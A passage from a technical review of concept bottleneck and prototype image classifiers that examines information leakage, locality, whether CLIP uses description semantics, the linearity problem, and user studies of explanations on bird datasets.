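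The best hard model comes within a percentage point of the best soft one. But its two accuracies are almost identical, as one would expect if it had learned to pick one of the 200 rows in the attribute table and fill in the remaining attributes from it. Predicting attributes in sequence makes that easier. Hard labels also aren't the only difference between the models, because the hard ones had a two-layer final step and the soft ones had a single linear layer. Based on the reported time per pass and number of passes, the sequential version took about five times as long to train as a soft model.

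When attributes are missing from the vocabulary, better prediction of the remaining ones can't make up for them. For this case, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no units, 100 of them for CUB. Users can include it in the prediction or average it out and rely on the named concepts alone. The difference between the two modes leads to a completeness score,

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

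which is 1 if the concepts contain everything the image reveals about the class and 0 if they contain nothing relevant. A low value warns that the vocabulary has gaps. The side channel doesn't make the missing information any easier to understand, but it does keep it out of the scores that have names.

### Whether the score depends on the right part of the image

A score can be free of leakage and still respond to the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues computed heat maps for individual concepts in bird models. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and several kinds of map for "leg color" missed the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training, so leakage alone can't explain it. The team suspected that the heat-map methods might be unsuitable for this purpose.

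In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) hid parts of the image instead of using heat maps. A model respects locality if its score for a concept depends only on the region that shows the concept. On CUB, they blacked out either the body part named in the concept or an unrelated part and measured the change in the concept's score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

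| Model | Named part hidden | Unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free bottleneck (text) | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |

So hiding the tail affected the tail's score barely more than hiding another part did. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour with the tail blacked out, presumably from the head and body. CUB's species-level labels probably encourage models to use other parts in this way, as they did in Saralajew and colleagues' patch-based model.

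A set of artificial images containing triangles and squares that varied independently of one another supports this reading. Hiding the relevant shape moved the score by 0.500, while hiding an irrelevant one moved it by only 0.052. However, by searching for disruptive changes outside the relevant shape, Raman and colleagues could still move the scores of seven-layer networks by more than 0.9, even though these networks made no mistakes on ordinary images.

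The bird results don't support Raman and colleagues' suggestion that newer models, such as concept embedding models, may help with locality. The sign of locality is that a score changes more when a relevant part is hidden than when an irrelevant part is. The newer models' scores changed less whichever part was hidden, and the gap between relevant and irrelevant parts was no larger.

### Concept embedding models

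Concept embedding models start from the view that a single number per concept is too little. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, give each concept two vectors, both computed from the image. One, ĉ⁺, represents the concept as present and the other, ĉ⁻, represents it as absent. From the two vectors, the model also estimates the probability p̂ that the concept is present, and then mixes them:

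ĉ = p̂ ĉ⁺ + (1 − p̂) ĉ⁻

The final layer receives the mixed vectors of all concepts, but the user sees only the probabilities. In one test on CUB with 28 concepts and a vector of 16 numbers for each, the user saw 28 probabilities while the final layer received 448 numbers.

The additional capacity helps most when the vocabulary is incomplete. On a dataset of celebrity faces with six attributes and 256 classes, the model was about five percentage points more accurate than a comparable network without concepts. On one artificial task, it beat ordinary bottlenecks by up to 45 points. With the full list of bird attributes, Raman and colleagues measured only a small benefit, 68.1% accuracy against 67.1% for a standard bottleneck.

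The drawback is that two birds with the same probability for "white wings" can have quite different vectors. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the vectors for this concept, they found one cluster of birds with white wings and another of birds without. Within each cluster, birds of the same species lay close together. The vector for "no white wings" therefore also contains information about the bird's species, which the final layer can use.

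The team regards such structure as a strength. Concept embedding models do well on the team's alignment score, which is high when images with similar vectors share the same concept label. But the score only tests whether the vectors contain the concept, not whether they also contain other information, as they do when there is leakage. The team also cites as evidence of interpretability that a simple classifier, using only the vectors for the 28 concepts, predicted CUB's other 84 attributes with 94.3% accuracy. Some of that accuracy reflects real correlations between attributes, but one would also expect it if the vectors encoded the species.

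### Penalising leakage during training

Moreau and colleagues keep one number per concept and make leakage part of what training minimises. Their model, f-CBM, processes an image and an accompanying text with CLIP, converts the two embeddings into concept scores, and predicts the class from those. Besides the usual class and concept errors, it has a third term, the square of

[I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)

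which grows when a score has more information about the class than its reference label, and also when it has less. The usual way of estimating mutual information sorts values into bins, which gives training no slope to follow. Moreau and colleagues use smooth density curves instead. They also replace the linear final layer with one that learns a separate curve for each pair of concept and class, because a final layer that is too simple can push the concept scores into compensating for it.

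On news articles with photographs, the penalty reduced task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 98.0%. Early in training, the scores for "athletic performance" differed between articles on food, music and technology, although the concept is irrelevant to those topics. By the end of training, the scores for the three groups nearly overlapped.

The bird results are less convincing. The columns marked "base" and "large" refer to two sizes of CLIP.

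| Model | Species accuracy, base | Task leakage, base | Species accuracy, large | Task leakage, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 91.3% | – | 95.8% | – |
| Independent bottleneck | 66.2% | 0.032 | 72.3% | 0.025 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 69.8% | 0.063 | 76.7% | 0.086 |
| f-CBM | 79.3% | 0.026 | 85.3% | 0.045 |

With the larger network, the independent bottleneck leaked less than f-CBM on birds, although Moreau and colleagues write that f-CBM leaks far less than its competitors on every dataset and with both networks. The test covered only 15 species. A program wrote the accompanying texts from the attribute labels, so the model could get from the text much of what it was supposed to detect in the photograph. The paper's reference labels for birds are also soft, because they come from a version of CLIP trained on the attributes. Any species information already in those labels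 doesn't count as leakage, even if it has little to do with the named attribute.

### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should try to control leakage rather than remove all of it. In practice, concept vocabularies are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a task will need. A model restricted to an incomplete vocabulary can't be accurate, and people won't use an inaccurate model, so the model needs leakage to supply the missing information.

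He calls leakage benign if each concept's representation can be split into a part C̄ that stands for the concept and a remainder R, and two conditions hold. First, the remainders together must contain the information about the class that is in the image but not in the concepts, so I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Second, the information about a concept that matters for the class must be in that concept's own C̄, where a person can change it. To encourage this, he adds a training term that measures the class error when all the concept scores have their true values.

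For his main test, Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of CUB's 112 attributes. A leaky model with 500 unnamed units next to the 22 named ones identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without the unnamed units. The two models detected the attributes about equally well. Of the five largest weights for each species, an average of 4.3 belonged to the same attributes in both models, compared with 4.5 for two independently trained bottlenecks with different random starts. Without the additional training term, the overlap was 2.0.

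This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named attributes much as the other model does, but it doesn't show how much of a decision they account for. Five hundred small weights can together outweigh five large ones, much as in LaBo. The leaky model was right on at least a quarter of the test birds where the other was wrong, and information outside the 22 displayed attributes probably decided many of these cases.

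Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete vocabulary can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. I(Y; X | C) does limit how well anyone can explain the bird's true species. But if a model predicts from hard labels alone, those labels fully explain its final step, even when the prediction is wrong. Someone auditing the model may care more about that explanation than about accuracy.

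His defence is also narrower than the title suggests. The unnamed units in his main test are separate from the concept scores, much like Havasi and colleagues' side channel, whereas the "black wings" score of 0.20 carries its information under a misleading name. He judges interpretability only by the standard measures, concedes that some leaky models stop responding properly to corrections, and doesn't try to rebut the worry that leakage lets a model exploit accidental correlations. Unnamed units are a reasonable compromise for a user who wants an accurate classifier and can accept a partial explanation, but his argument gives little reason to tolerate leakage inside a named score.

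### Concepts learned from the wrong images

Post-hoc bottlenecks can go wrong even if the final step uses no information beyond the concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this with artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, for which they knew every true concept. They learned the concept vectors from different sets of images and tried two final steps on each. One was an ordinary trained classifier, and the other was the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes, fixed in advance so that it couldn't adapt to faulty scores.

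| Source of the concepts | Trained classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| Images from the task itself | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract patterns from outside the task | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 100% | 4% |
| True labels, a quarter of them randomly wrong | 100% | 98% |

The vectors learned from abstract patterns recognised concepts such as "striped" with 98% accuracy in those patterns but 77% in the task's images. The correct rule fails on the scores for the task's images because they no longer match the concepts. Training a classifier on the scores hides this failure, because the classifier can learn whatever relation holds between the faulty scores and the classes. The perfect accuracy in the first column shows that the scores still contain class information, so there may well be leakage too, but removing it wouldn't make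 the scores correct.

Grounding DINO's result of 4% is barely better than guessing among 36 classes. It was trained on natural photographs and performed poorly on geometric shapes on a white background, so it would probably do better on photographs of birds.

### What hard labels cure, and what remains for text

Hard labels remove the kind of leakage in the "black wings" example, because 0.10 and 0.20 both become 0. But a list of hard labels can still encode the species. Eight yes-or-no answers have 256 combinations, enough to give each of CUB's 200 species its own code, and a bottleneck has 112 such answers. Training the final step on true attribute labels matters at least as much as using hard labels, because training then can't reward the model for using such a code.

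The main drawback of rounding concept scores to yes or no is lower accuracy when the concept vocabulary is incomplete. Rounding also discards uncertainty, since a half-hidden wing has to count as either black or not black. A rounded score can still depend on the wrong part of the bird or come from a badly learned concept vector.

Scores named by text can have all of these faults. LaBo and the label-free bottleneck use soft scores, the kind that leaked information in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments. In Moreau and colleagues' comparison on birds, the label-free bottleneck had the highest task leakage with both networks. Its scores also responded equally to relevant and irrelevant body parts, and labels from CLIP led to unfaithful concepts even for simple shapes.

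Hard labels are more difficult to introduce for text descriptions. Someone would have to choose a similarity threshold for each phrase, above which it counts as present, and without annotations there is nothing to check that threshold against. Leakage measures have the same problem because they need a true label c for comparison. If CLIP also supplies that label, a low value shows only that the model adds little to the information about the species already in CLIP's own scores.

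## Whether classifiers use what the descriptions say

Without annotations, nobody can count the errors in a text-based concept score, but a cruder check is to replace the descriptions with wrong ones and see whether the predictions change. If a model still recognises a cardinal when the description gives it another bird's crown instead of a "distinctive red crest", the crest wasn't the reason for its answer.

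Text-based classifiers can classify images without using what their descriptions say. In Menon and Vondrick's method, every text that CLIP scores includes the class name, which may be enough to identify the class. LaBo and the label-free bottleneck leave out the class names, but they train a layer of weights on the phrase scores, and this layer can learn to use any score that differs between species, whether or not the phrase describes that difference.

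### Wrong descriptors for the right birds

Pham and colleagues ran the swap test on CUB. They replaced each descriptor with one from another, arbitrarily chosen species, then measured the accuracy of their own part-based model, PEEB, and of Menon and Vondrick's method with a small version of CLIP.

| Model | Original descriptors | Wrong descriptors |
|---|---|---|
| Menon and Vondrick, with class names | 53.78% | 52.88% |
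| Menon and Vondrick, without class names | 5.89% | 0.59% |
| PEEB, which never uses class names | 64.33% | 0.88% |

CLIP reached 52.02% with the class names alone. Adding the right descriptors raised this by less than two points, and about half of that gain remained when the descriptors were wrong. With the right descriptors but no names, CLIP identified 5.89% of the birds, about twelve times the 0.5% expected from guessing. CLIP therefore gets some information from the descriptors, but not much.

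Pham and colleagues also replaced the common names with scientific ones, such as *Passerina ciris* for the Painted Bunting. These are much rarer on the internet, where CLIP's training texts came from. Accuracy fell to 7.66% for Menon and Vondrick's method and to 5.95% for CLIP without descriptors. If CLIP were using the descriptors to identify the birds, they should have made up for more of the loss.

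PEEB's drop to 0.88% shows that its predictions depend on the text, but not that they depend on what the words mean to a reader. The training data for the 64.33% result excluded CUB's test photographs but included other photographs of the same species, along with the phrases GPT-4 had written for those species. Twelve phrases that always accompany photographs of cardinals could work as a long name for cardinals, and exchanging them would then lower accuracy as much as exchanging names would.

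PEEB's accuracy of 17.9% after training without any CUB species is better evidence that it uses the meaning of the descriptions, because it can't have learned a description as a name for a species it has never seen. But the two training sets were similar in size, so the large gap between 17.9% and 64.33% comes from familiarity with the species and their phrases. In the same kind of test on NABirds, which has 555 classes of North American birds, PEEB's accuracy was only 7.47%, about one percentage point higher than that of Menon and Vondrick's method with scientific names.

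### Random words after the class name

If wrong descriptors help almost as much as right ones, the added text may not need to describe anything. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced GPT-3's phrases with random words, such as "foot loud", and random characters, such as "jmhj, !J#m", but kept the class name in each prompt. In separate tests, they gave every class the same random selection of GPT-3's descriptors and gave each class another class's complete list.

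| Text after the class name | Average of eight datasets | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.34% | 51.28% |
| GPT-3's descriptors | 58.56% | 52.47% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% | 52.38% |
| One random selection for all classes | 58.16% | 52.64% |
| Another class's complete list | 55.03% | 52.52% |

Roth and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from averaging. Each addition shifts the embedding of "waffle" a little, and the average of many shifted embeddings represents the class more reliably than a single prompt. Larger versions of CLIP gave similar results, with 69.14% for descriptors and 68.95% for random text.

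CLIP doesn't ignore the words entirely. In the last row of the table, replacing each class's list with another class's complete list lowered the average below that of plain CLIP. Random additions probably pull the embedding in many directions and largely cancel out, whereas a coherent description of another class pulls it consistently towards that class. On CUB the swap did no harm, presumably because another bird's list still describes a bird. CLIP's sensitivity to the text therefore seems too coarse for telling species apart, which the explanation is supposed to help with.

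Roth and colleagues also scored each class by its best-matching descriptor instead of the average across its descriptors. Accuracy over eleven datasets fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below plain CLIP. They take this as a sign that CLIP can't use the extra meaning. This is weaker evidence than the random-word result, because even a person can rarely identify a bird from one matching feature, such as a yellow belly.

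Adding a general category to the prompt, as in "a photo of a food: a waffle", was more successful. It resolves ambiguous names such as "boxer", which can be a dog or an athlete, and it raised accuracy on satellite images from 40.78% to 48.86%. On CUB, the category "bird" raised accuracy to 52.23%, but the irrelevant categories "food" and "land use" raised it to 52.47% and 52.62%. An improvement in accuracy therefore doesn't show that CLIP used the meaning of the added word.

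### Descriptions that have to work without the name

*MADS* (2025) reports that later methods, including those that use descriptions from GPT-4, still rely heavily on class names. Including the names also makes it harder to tell which descriptions are good. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared an alignment score for sets of descriptors with classification accuracy, and found clear trends only after removing the class names.

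Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, designed a test in which averaging over many versions of the name can't help. The name appears in one text only, and all the others are bare descriptions. With D(c) as the set of texts for class c, the score is

s(c, x) = [w · φ(name, x) + mean of φ(d, x)] / |D(c)|

where φ is CLIP's similarity, d runs over the descriptions and w sets the weight of the name. With w at zero, descriptions from a language model identified 3.47% of the birds in CUB, and randomly assigned ones identified 0.43%.

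Ma and colleagues then chose descriptions separately for each photograph. CLIP uses the class names to shortlist three species. A lookup table holds the average similarity of every description to a few labelled photographs of each species. For each shortlisted species, the method keeps the descriptions whose average is highest relative to the other two. Using these descriptions with w at zero, CLIP identified 41.53% of the birds. The researchers conclude that CLIP does benefit from what descriptions mean, provided the right ones are selected.

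The comparison with 3.47% is less impressive because the class names had already narrowed 200 species to three, and picking one of the three at random would give up to 33%. The random descriptions scored about as low as guessing among all 200 species, so the baselines apparently weren't limited to three. CLIP reached 51.69% with the name alone.

In a more informative control from the same paper, Ma and colleagues applied their selection method to both GPT-3's descriptions and a random pool of descriptions, this time including the class name at its best weight. On CUB, accuracy was 53.80% with GPT-3's descriptions and 52.31% with the random pool. On a dataset of flowers, the figures were 66.37% and 66.12%, both more than three points above plain CLIP. The content of the pool made some difference for birds but almost none for flowers, so the labelled photographs used in the selection must have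 supplied nearly all the gain for flowers.

*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) confirms that descriptors perform very poorly when tested alone, and improves them by using images from the task to choose attributes from a fixed pool. Both methods select phrases whose scores separate the classes in CLIP's embedding space, whether or not the phrases are true of the bird. Writing descriptions from photographs addresses their accuracy more directly. In *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B describes ten images of each class, and a language model merges the results into one description.

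*Follow-up Differential Descriptions* (Esfandiarpoor and Bach, 2024) gives the clearest sign that the content of descriptions matters. It notes that brown plumage distinguishes a sparrow from a goldfinch but not from a wren. Its method finds the classes that CLIP is likely to confuse and prompts GPT-3.5 for visible differences between each pair. On CUB, descriptions of these differences gave 53.62% accuracy, compared with 52.28% for descriptions that didn't separate the confusable species. With the larger CLIP model, the figures were 65.79% and 64.38%. The class names were present in both cases, so the extra 1.3 to 1.4 points probably reflect the descriptions' content, but the effect is small.

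### Random words in a trained bottleneck

If a model learns weights for its phrases, high accuracy without the class name doesn't show that it uses what the phrases say. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3's attributes with random combinations of one to five English words, such as "boy champagne" and "allied whose acrobat". CLIP scored each image against every phrase, and a linear layer learned to predict the class from the scores. Across eight datasets, large sets of GPT-3's attributes gave almost the same accuracy as random words.

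In Yan and colleagues' plot for CUB, random words matched the attributes in accuracy with 512 phrases and were still competitive with 256, but their accuracy dropped sharply with 64. Yan and colleagues also tried phrases similar to each other, such as "red wings" and "orange wings". These did worse than random words in large sets but better in small ones.

The proposed explanation for this pattern is geometric. An image embedding from this version of CLIP has 512 numbers, and the embeddings of random phrases point in nearly unrelated directions. Measuring an image along 512 such directions preserves all the information in its embedding, much as measuring along any two different directions is enough to locate a point on a map. The linear layer can then classify the image as if it had received the embedding directly. Phrases about wings point in similar directions, so they preserve less of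 this information, but their relevance to birds helps when only a few phrases can be used.

### How two linear layers become one

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call the underlying weakness the linearity problem. Suppose that the concept scores are a linear function of the embedding z and the class scores are a linear function of the concept scores. Leaving out constants,

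c = Az and y = Bc, so y = B(Az) = (BA)z

The product BA is a single matrix, so the whole model computes the same thing as a linear probe on the embedding.

A small example with invented numbers and weights shows how this affects an explanation. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the best linear probe uses z₁ as the score for species A and z₂ as the score for species B. A photograph has z = (3, 1). One model has the concepts "black wings" and "red shoulder patch", and another has two random strings from Tapli and colleagues' experiments.

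| Concepts | Concept scores | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "black wings", "red shoulder patch" | z₁ + z₂ = 4, z₁ − z₂ = 2 | ½·4 + ½·2 = 3 | ½·4 − ½·2 = 1 |
| "yeoxs", "mdacdbud" | 2z₁ + z₂ = 7, z₁ + z₂ = 4 | 7 − 4 = 3 | −7 + 2·4 = 1 |

In matrix form, with semicolons separating the rows, the two products BA are

[½ ½; ½ −½] [1 1; 1 −1] = [1 0; 0 1]

[1 −1; −1 2] [2 1; 1 1] = [1 0; 0 1]

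Both models reproduce the probe's output exactly on every photograph. For this one, the first model's explanation shows black wings adding two points to species A and the shoulder patch adding one, while the second's shows "yeoxs" adding seven and "mdacdbud" subtracting four. Because the two models have identical accuracy, comparing their accuracy can't establish which explanation to believe.

The first explanation may still be right. If z₁ + z₂ rises with black wings and nothing else, the label is correct even though the layers can be multiplied into one. But because of the linearity problem, the classifier's accuracy is not evidence for the labels, so other evidence is needed.

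The collapse also has limits, because the choice of concepts matters when there are fewer concepts than numbers in the embedding. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and each model may have only one concept. If the concept's score is z₁ + z₂, birds at (3, 1) and (1, 3) both get 4, and no final layer can separate them. If the score is z₁ − z₂, they get 2 and −2, so a final layer can separate them with that one concept.

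Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a general version of this for a concept layer whose weights are random and untrained. Let the embedding have d numbers and the layer k concepts. For a linear probe with weights w, the average squared error E(k) of the best imitation built on the random concepts satisfies

E(k) ≤ λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d

where λ is the variance of the embeddings in the direction in which they vary most. With d = 512, the bound falls by half at 256 random concepts and reaches zero at 512. At 64 concepts it is still seven eighths of its full size, which fits the drop that Yan and colleagues saw. (The bound concerns the class scores, so it doesn't translate directly into accuracy.)

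Tapli and colleagues tested the extreme case on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. One vocabulary consisted of random strings of letters. Another came from the Wikipedia article on Roman law and included "jurisprudentes" and "fifth". A linear bottleneck reached more than 85% accuracy with either, while a linear probe on the same network reached 91.3%. The network was ResNet-50, whose standard embedding has 2,048 numbers, so the 2,500 random strings were enough for a complete collapse.

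A bottleneck with two linear layers is always equivalent to some linear probe, but its behavior can still depend on its concepts, because a small vocabulary or a restricted final layer may keep it from matching the best probe. The label-free bottleneck for CUB has 211 concepts and only 25 to 35 weights per species, so its choice of concepts can make a difference. LaBo uses 10,000 phrases for CUB, which is too many to limit the model in this way.

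### Small vocabularies and few weights

In response to their finding, Yan and colleagues looked for small sets of attributes. Their method first learns a fixed number of directions in the embedding space that help separate the classes. It then replaces each direction with the nearest attribute from GPT-3's pool and trains a new linear layer on the chosen attributes. With 32 attributes for all 200 bird species, the method's accuracy was 60.27%, compared with 40.58% for 32 attributes picked at random from the same pool. With eight attributes, its accuracy was 31.67%.

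A person can read 32 phrases, and replacing them at random clearly lowers accuracy. But the method chooses a phrase because its embedding lies near a direction that is useful for classification, and nobody checks whether CLIP's score for "sloping forehead" is higher for birds with sloping foreheads. When Yan and colleagues chose from attributes that GPT-3 had written for ImageNet's classes instead of CUB's, accuracy on CUB was 60.41%. ImageNet includes some birds, but the result makes it doubtful that the 32 phrases capture specialised knowledge of the species in CUB.

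Srivastava and colleagues limit the number of weights instead. They count the non-zero weights in the final layer and divide by the number of classes, and call the result the number of effective concepts. They recommend comparing models at an average of five concepts per class, few enough for a user to read easily. The table gives accuracy on CUB under that limit for two image networks, CLIP's and ResNet-18.

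| Concept layer | CLIP network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 25.37% | 68.91% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 31.35% | 53.51% |
| LaBo | 41.97% | – |
| VLG-CBM | 60.38% | 75.79% |

With CLIP, the limit works as Srivastava and colleagues intended. Random concepts score far below their own model, VLG-CBM, and a high score becomes harder to reach without useful concepts. With ResNet-18, the random layer still identified 68.91% of the birds, 15 points more than the label-free bottleneck. This network was already trained on CUB's species, so its embeddings probably separate them so well that a few random directions are enough to tell them apart. Limiting the number of concepts is therefore a poor safeguard when the underlying network was already trained on the classes.

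The limit on weights per class also makes it easier to show readers nearly everything that affects a class's score. Explanations of bottleneck models often show only the five most important concepts for a class, although many more affect the score. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights per class, 49% of the label-free bottleneck's predictions on CUB changed, as did 81% of LaBo's. Only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, as expected, since it has about five weights per class to begin with. A list of five concepts therefore describes nearly all of VLG-CBM's final step, though the concepts' names may still be inaccurate.

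### Labels from boxes in the image

VLG-CBM also tries to make the names accurate, by training its concepts on evidence that a detector has located in the photographs. It works in four steps:

1. A language model lists candidate phrases for each class, as in the label-free bottleneck.
2. The object detector Grounding DINO searches each training image for the phrases on its class's list and draws a box around each match. The procedure discards boxes with low confidence, and phrases that never get a box. This should remove most phrases for things that can't be seen, such as "loud music".
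3. A concept layer learns from hard labels, with a 1 for each phrase that has a box in the image and a 0 for every other phrase. Some training images are crops of a single box, and their only positive label is the phrase for that box.
4. A linear layer with few weights predicts the class.

The label for "red head" depends on a particular region of the image, and the concept layer learns from crops to recognise the feature without the rest of the bird. This gives the label a better basis for its meaning than a similarity score for the whole image would.

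But the detector searches only for phrases listed for the image's own class. As in Zhao and colleagues' partially shared model, a visible feature that isn't listed for that class gets a 0, so the labels still contain information about the species. The detector can also be wrong, as it was on Schmalwasser and colleagues' geometric shapes.

PEEB also matches phrases to parts, but it adds up the twelve similarities without learning a weight for each phrase and species. If someone replaces the phrases, no final layer can adapt to the new scores. This is why wrong descriptors ruin PEEB's accuracy, while a bottleneck retrained on random words can recover. Pham and colleagues changed the words after training, whereas Yan and colleagues changed them before, so the two experiments test different things. Training a version of PEEB from the start on consistently exchanged phrases would show how far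 it uses them as mere names.

### A nonlinear concept layer

To fix this, Tapli and colleagues compute the concept scores with two linear layers and a ReLU between them, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The ReLU prevents the layers from being combined into one matrix acting on the embedding. With this change, replacing the relevant concepts with meaningless ones lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points. The results with meaningless concepts also varied much more between training runs.

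The model is now sensitive to its vocabulary, but some of the old problem remains. The concept scores are still a linear function of h, the output of the ReLU, and the class scores are still a linear function of the concept scores, so the two steps again combine into a linear probe on h. But h is now trained to predict the concept scores, and it probably keeps less information about the classes when the concepts are random strings. The model reached 85.5% accuracy with relevant concepts, so a 25-point drop leaves about 60% with meaningless ones, compared with 1% for guessing.

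The team also proposes a test that doesn't depend on accuracy. For each image, it takes the 100 concepts with the highest scores, converts the scores into shares p that add up to 1, and computes the entropy

H = −Σ p log p

A low entropy H means that a few concepts stand out. If all 100 had equal shares, H would be 4.61. On ImageNet100, relevant concepts averaged 3.66 and Roman law terms 4.50, equivalent to about 39 and 90 equally strong concepts. On CUB, the dataset's human-chosen attributes averaged 4.31 and Roman law terms 4.49, equivalent to about 74 and 89. The vision-language model in this test responded only slightly more selectively to bird attributes such as "black wings" than to legal terms. Low entropy wouldn't prove that the right concepts stood out, but entropy this high is a reason for caution about text-based scores for birds.

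### Vision-language models after CLIP

Some of these failures might be specific to CLIP, which dates from 2021, but the linearity problem is not. Tapli and colleagues got their random-string results with scores from SAIL, a vision-language model from 2025, and the algebra holds for any embedding.

Newer models lose less accuracy when they use concepts. With the image network Perception Encoder and concept scores from SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP, Tapli and colleagues' nonlinear bottleneck reached 96.14% on ImageNet100, against 96.56% for a linear probe. The gap is small partly because an extra training term makes the bottleneck imitate the probe's class scores. The researchers acknowledge that the resulting concepts still need to be checked for hidden class information, and imitating a model that doesn't use concepts seems likely to introduce it.

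General-purpose models can also take all the descriptions as input along with the photograph. Pham and colleagues gave PEEB's descriptions of all 200 species to GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 model for images and text, and asked it to choose the species shown. It identified 69.4% of the birds, more than PEEB did without training on CUB itself. However, the prompt included the species names, and the team didn't repeat the test with wrong descriptions, so the result can't show how much GPT-4V relied on PEEB's descriptions.

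*Rounded or Streamlined Head?* (2026) tests more directly whether newer models connect a phrase with the right part of a bird. It uses hand-drawn outlines of body parts for 70 of CUB's species, along with phrases from GPT-5 such as "crisp white forehead plane". The score measures how closely the region a model selects for a phrase matches the outlined part, with 100 for a perfect overlap. When the models had to find both the bird and the part themselves, CLIP scored 44.0 for plain part names but only 9.8 for parts with a description. Some of the drop is unavoidable because there are more descriptions than parts to confuse. DINOv3.txt, a more recent model, scored 29.3 with descriptions, about three times CLIP's score.

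DINOv2.txt, the version before it, scored only 5.4. It was worse than CLIP at finding the features that its explanations would name, but it classified birds more accurately. In a bottleneck with ten concepts per species, it identified 76.9% of the birds in CUB, while CLIP identified 67.8%.

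## Whether people can understand the explanations

Even a concept score that responds to the right part of the bird is no help to someone who misreads it. Supporters of all three kinds of concept claim that theirs suits human readers. Poeta and colleagues, for example, write that concept-based explanations "better resemble the way humans reason and explain". Few researchers have tested such claims on people, and those who have done so measured different things:

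- preference, meaning which explanations people like or say they would use
- understanding of the concept, such as recognising "black wings" in a photograph or seeing what two matched patches have in common
- ability to predict or check the model, meaning whether people can work out from the explanation which class the model chose, or whether that choice is correct

A birdwatcher might like an explanation that shows two matching wing patches, but assume the network matched them by colour when it was responding to texture. She might still guess the predicted species correctly, because the display shows which species scored highest.

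### Whether matched patches look alike to people

A prototype explanation makes sense only if the network's similarity scores match the user's judgment of which patches look alike. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi et al., 2021) tested whether ProtoPNets trained on CUB can give low similarity scores to patches that look alike to people, and high scores to patches that look different.

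They first looked for patches that resemble each other to the network but not to a person. They started from a photograph in which the network correctly matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head. They then changed pixels in selected areas by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for people to notice. They chose the changes to lower the similarity to the prototype at the head and raise it elsewhere. In one example, the network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had given the head. The researchers used only photographs that the network classified correctly before and after the change, so the prediction did not reveal that the explanation no longer made sense.

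Such tailored noise is unlikely to occur by accident, but their other experiment is more realistic. Before training, they saved the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files. Compressed test photographs of these species then matched their prototypes well, while the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to a person, scored much lower. The network had learned to treat traces of compression as evidence for a species, and users could not see this from the matched patches. Something similar could happen whenever training images come from several sources. Hoffmann and colleagues had no participants and judged the likeness themselves, which is reasonable when comparing a head with a stomach. They also report that training on altered images makes ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate.

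In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate the matches. For ProtoTree, a model that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, the ratings were practically unrelated to the model's similarity scores (correlation 0.06). For ProtoPNet, the team calculated rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in two studies and concluded that people and the model disagree there too. That conclusion is less well supported, because a negative correlation in this analysis would mean agreement. The reported p-values (0.49 and 0.12) also suggest only about ten data points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

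### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

HIVE was designed mainly to test whether explanations help people check a model. Kim, Meister and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each. In one task, workers saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and picked the correct one. The team hid the species names so that workers couldn't rely on knowledge of birds.

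The table shows the results on CUB. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heat maps. The last column covers photographs that the model classified correctly, and guessing would give 25%.

| Explanation | Accepted correct predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | Picked the correct one of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
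| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Workers accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every type of explanation. The team calls this confirmation bias and concludes that explanations create trust even when the model is wrong. However, no group judged predictions without an explanation, so the workers may simply have tended to say yes.

Which method did best depended on the task. With ProtoPNet's explanations, workers accepted correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, the largest gap of any method. With Grad-CAM's, the gap was only 5 points. When workers could compare four explanations, Grad-CAM did best by a wide margin. But its advantage vanished for photographs that the model had misclassified, where workers using it found the true species 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The team didn't run this version with prototypes.

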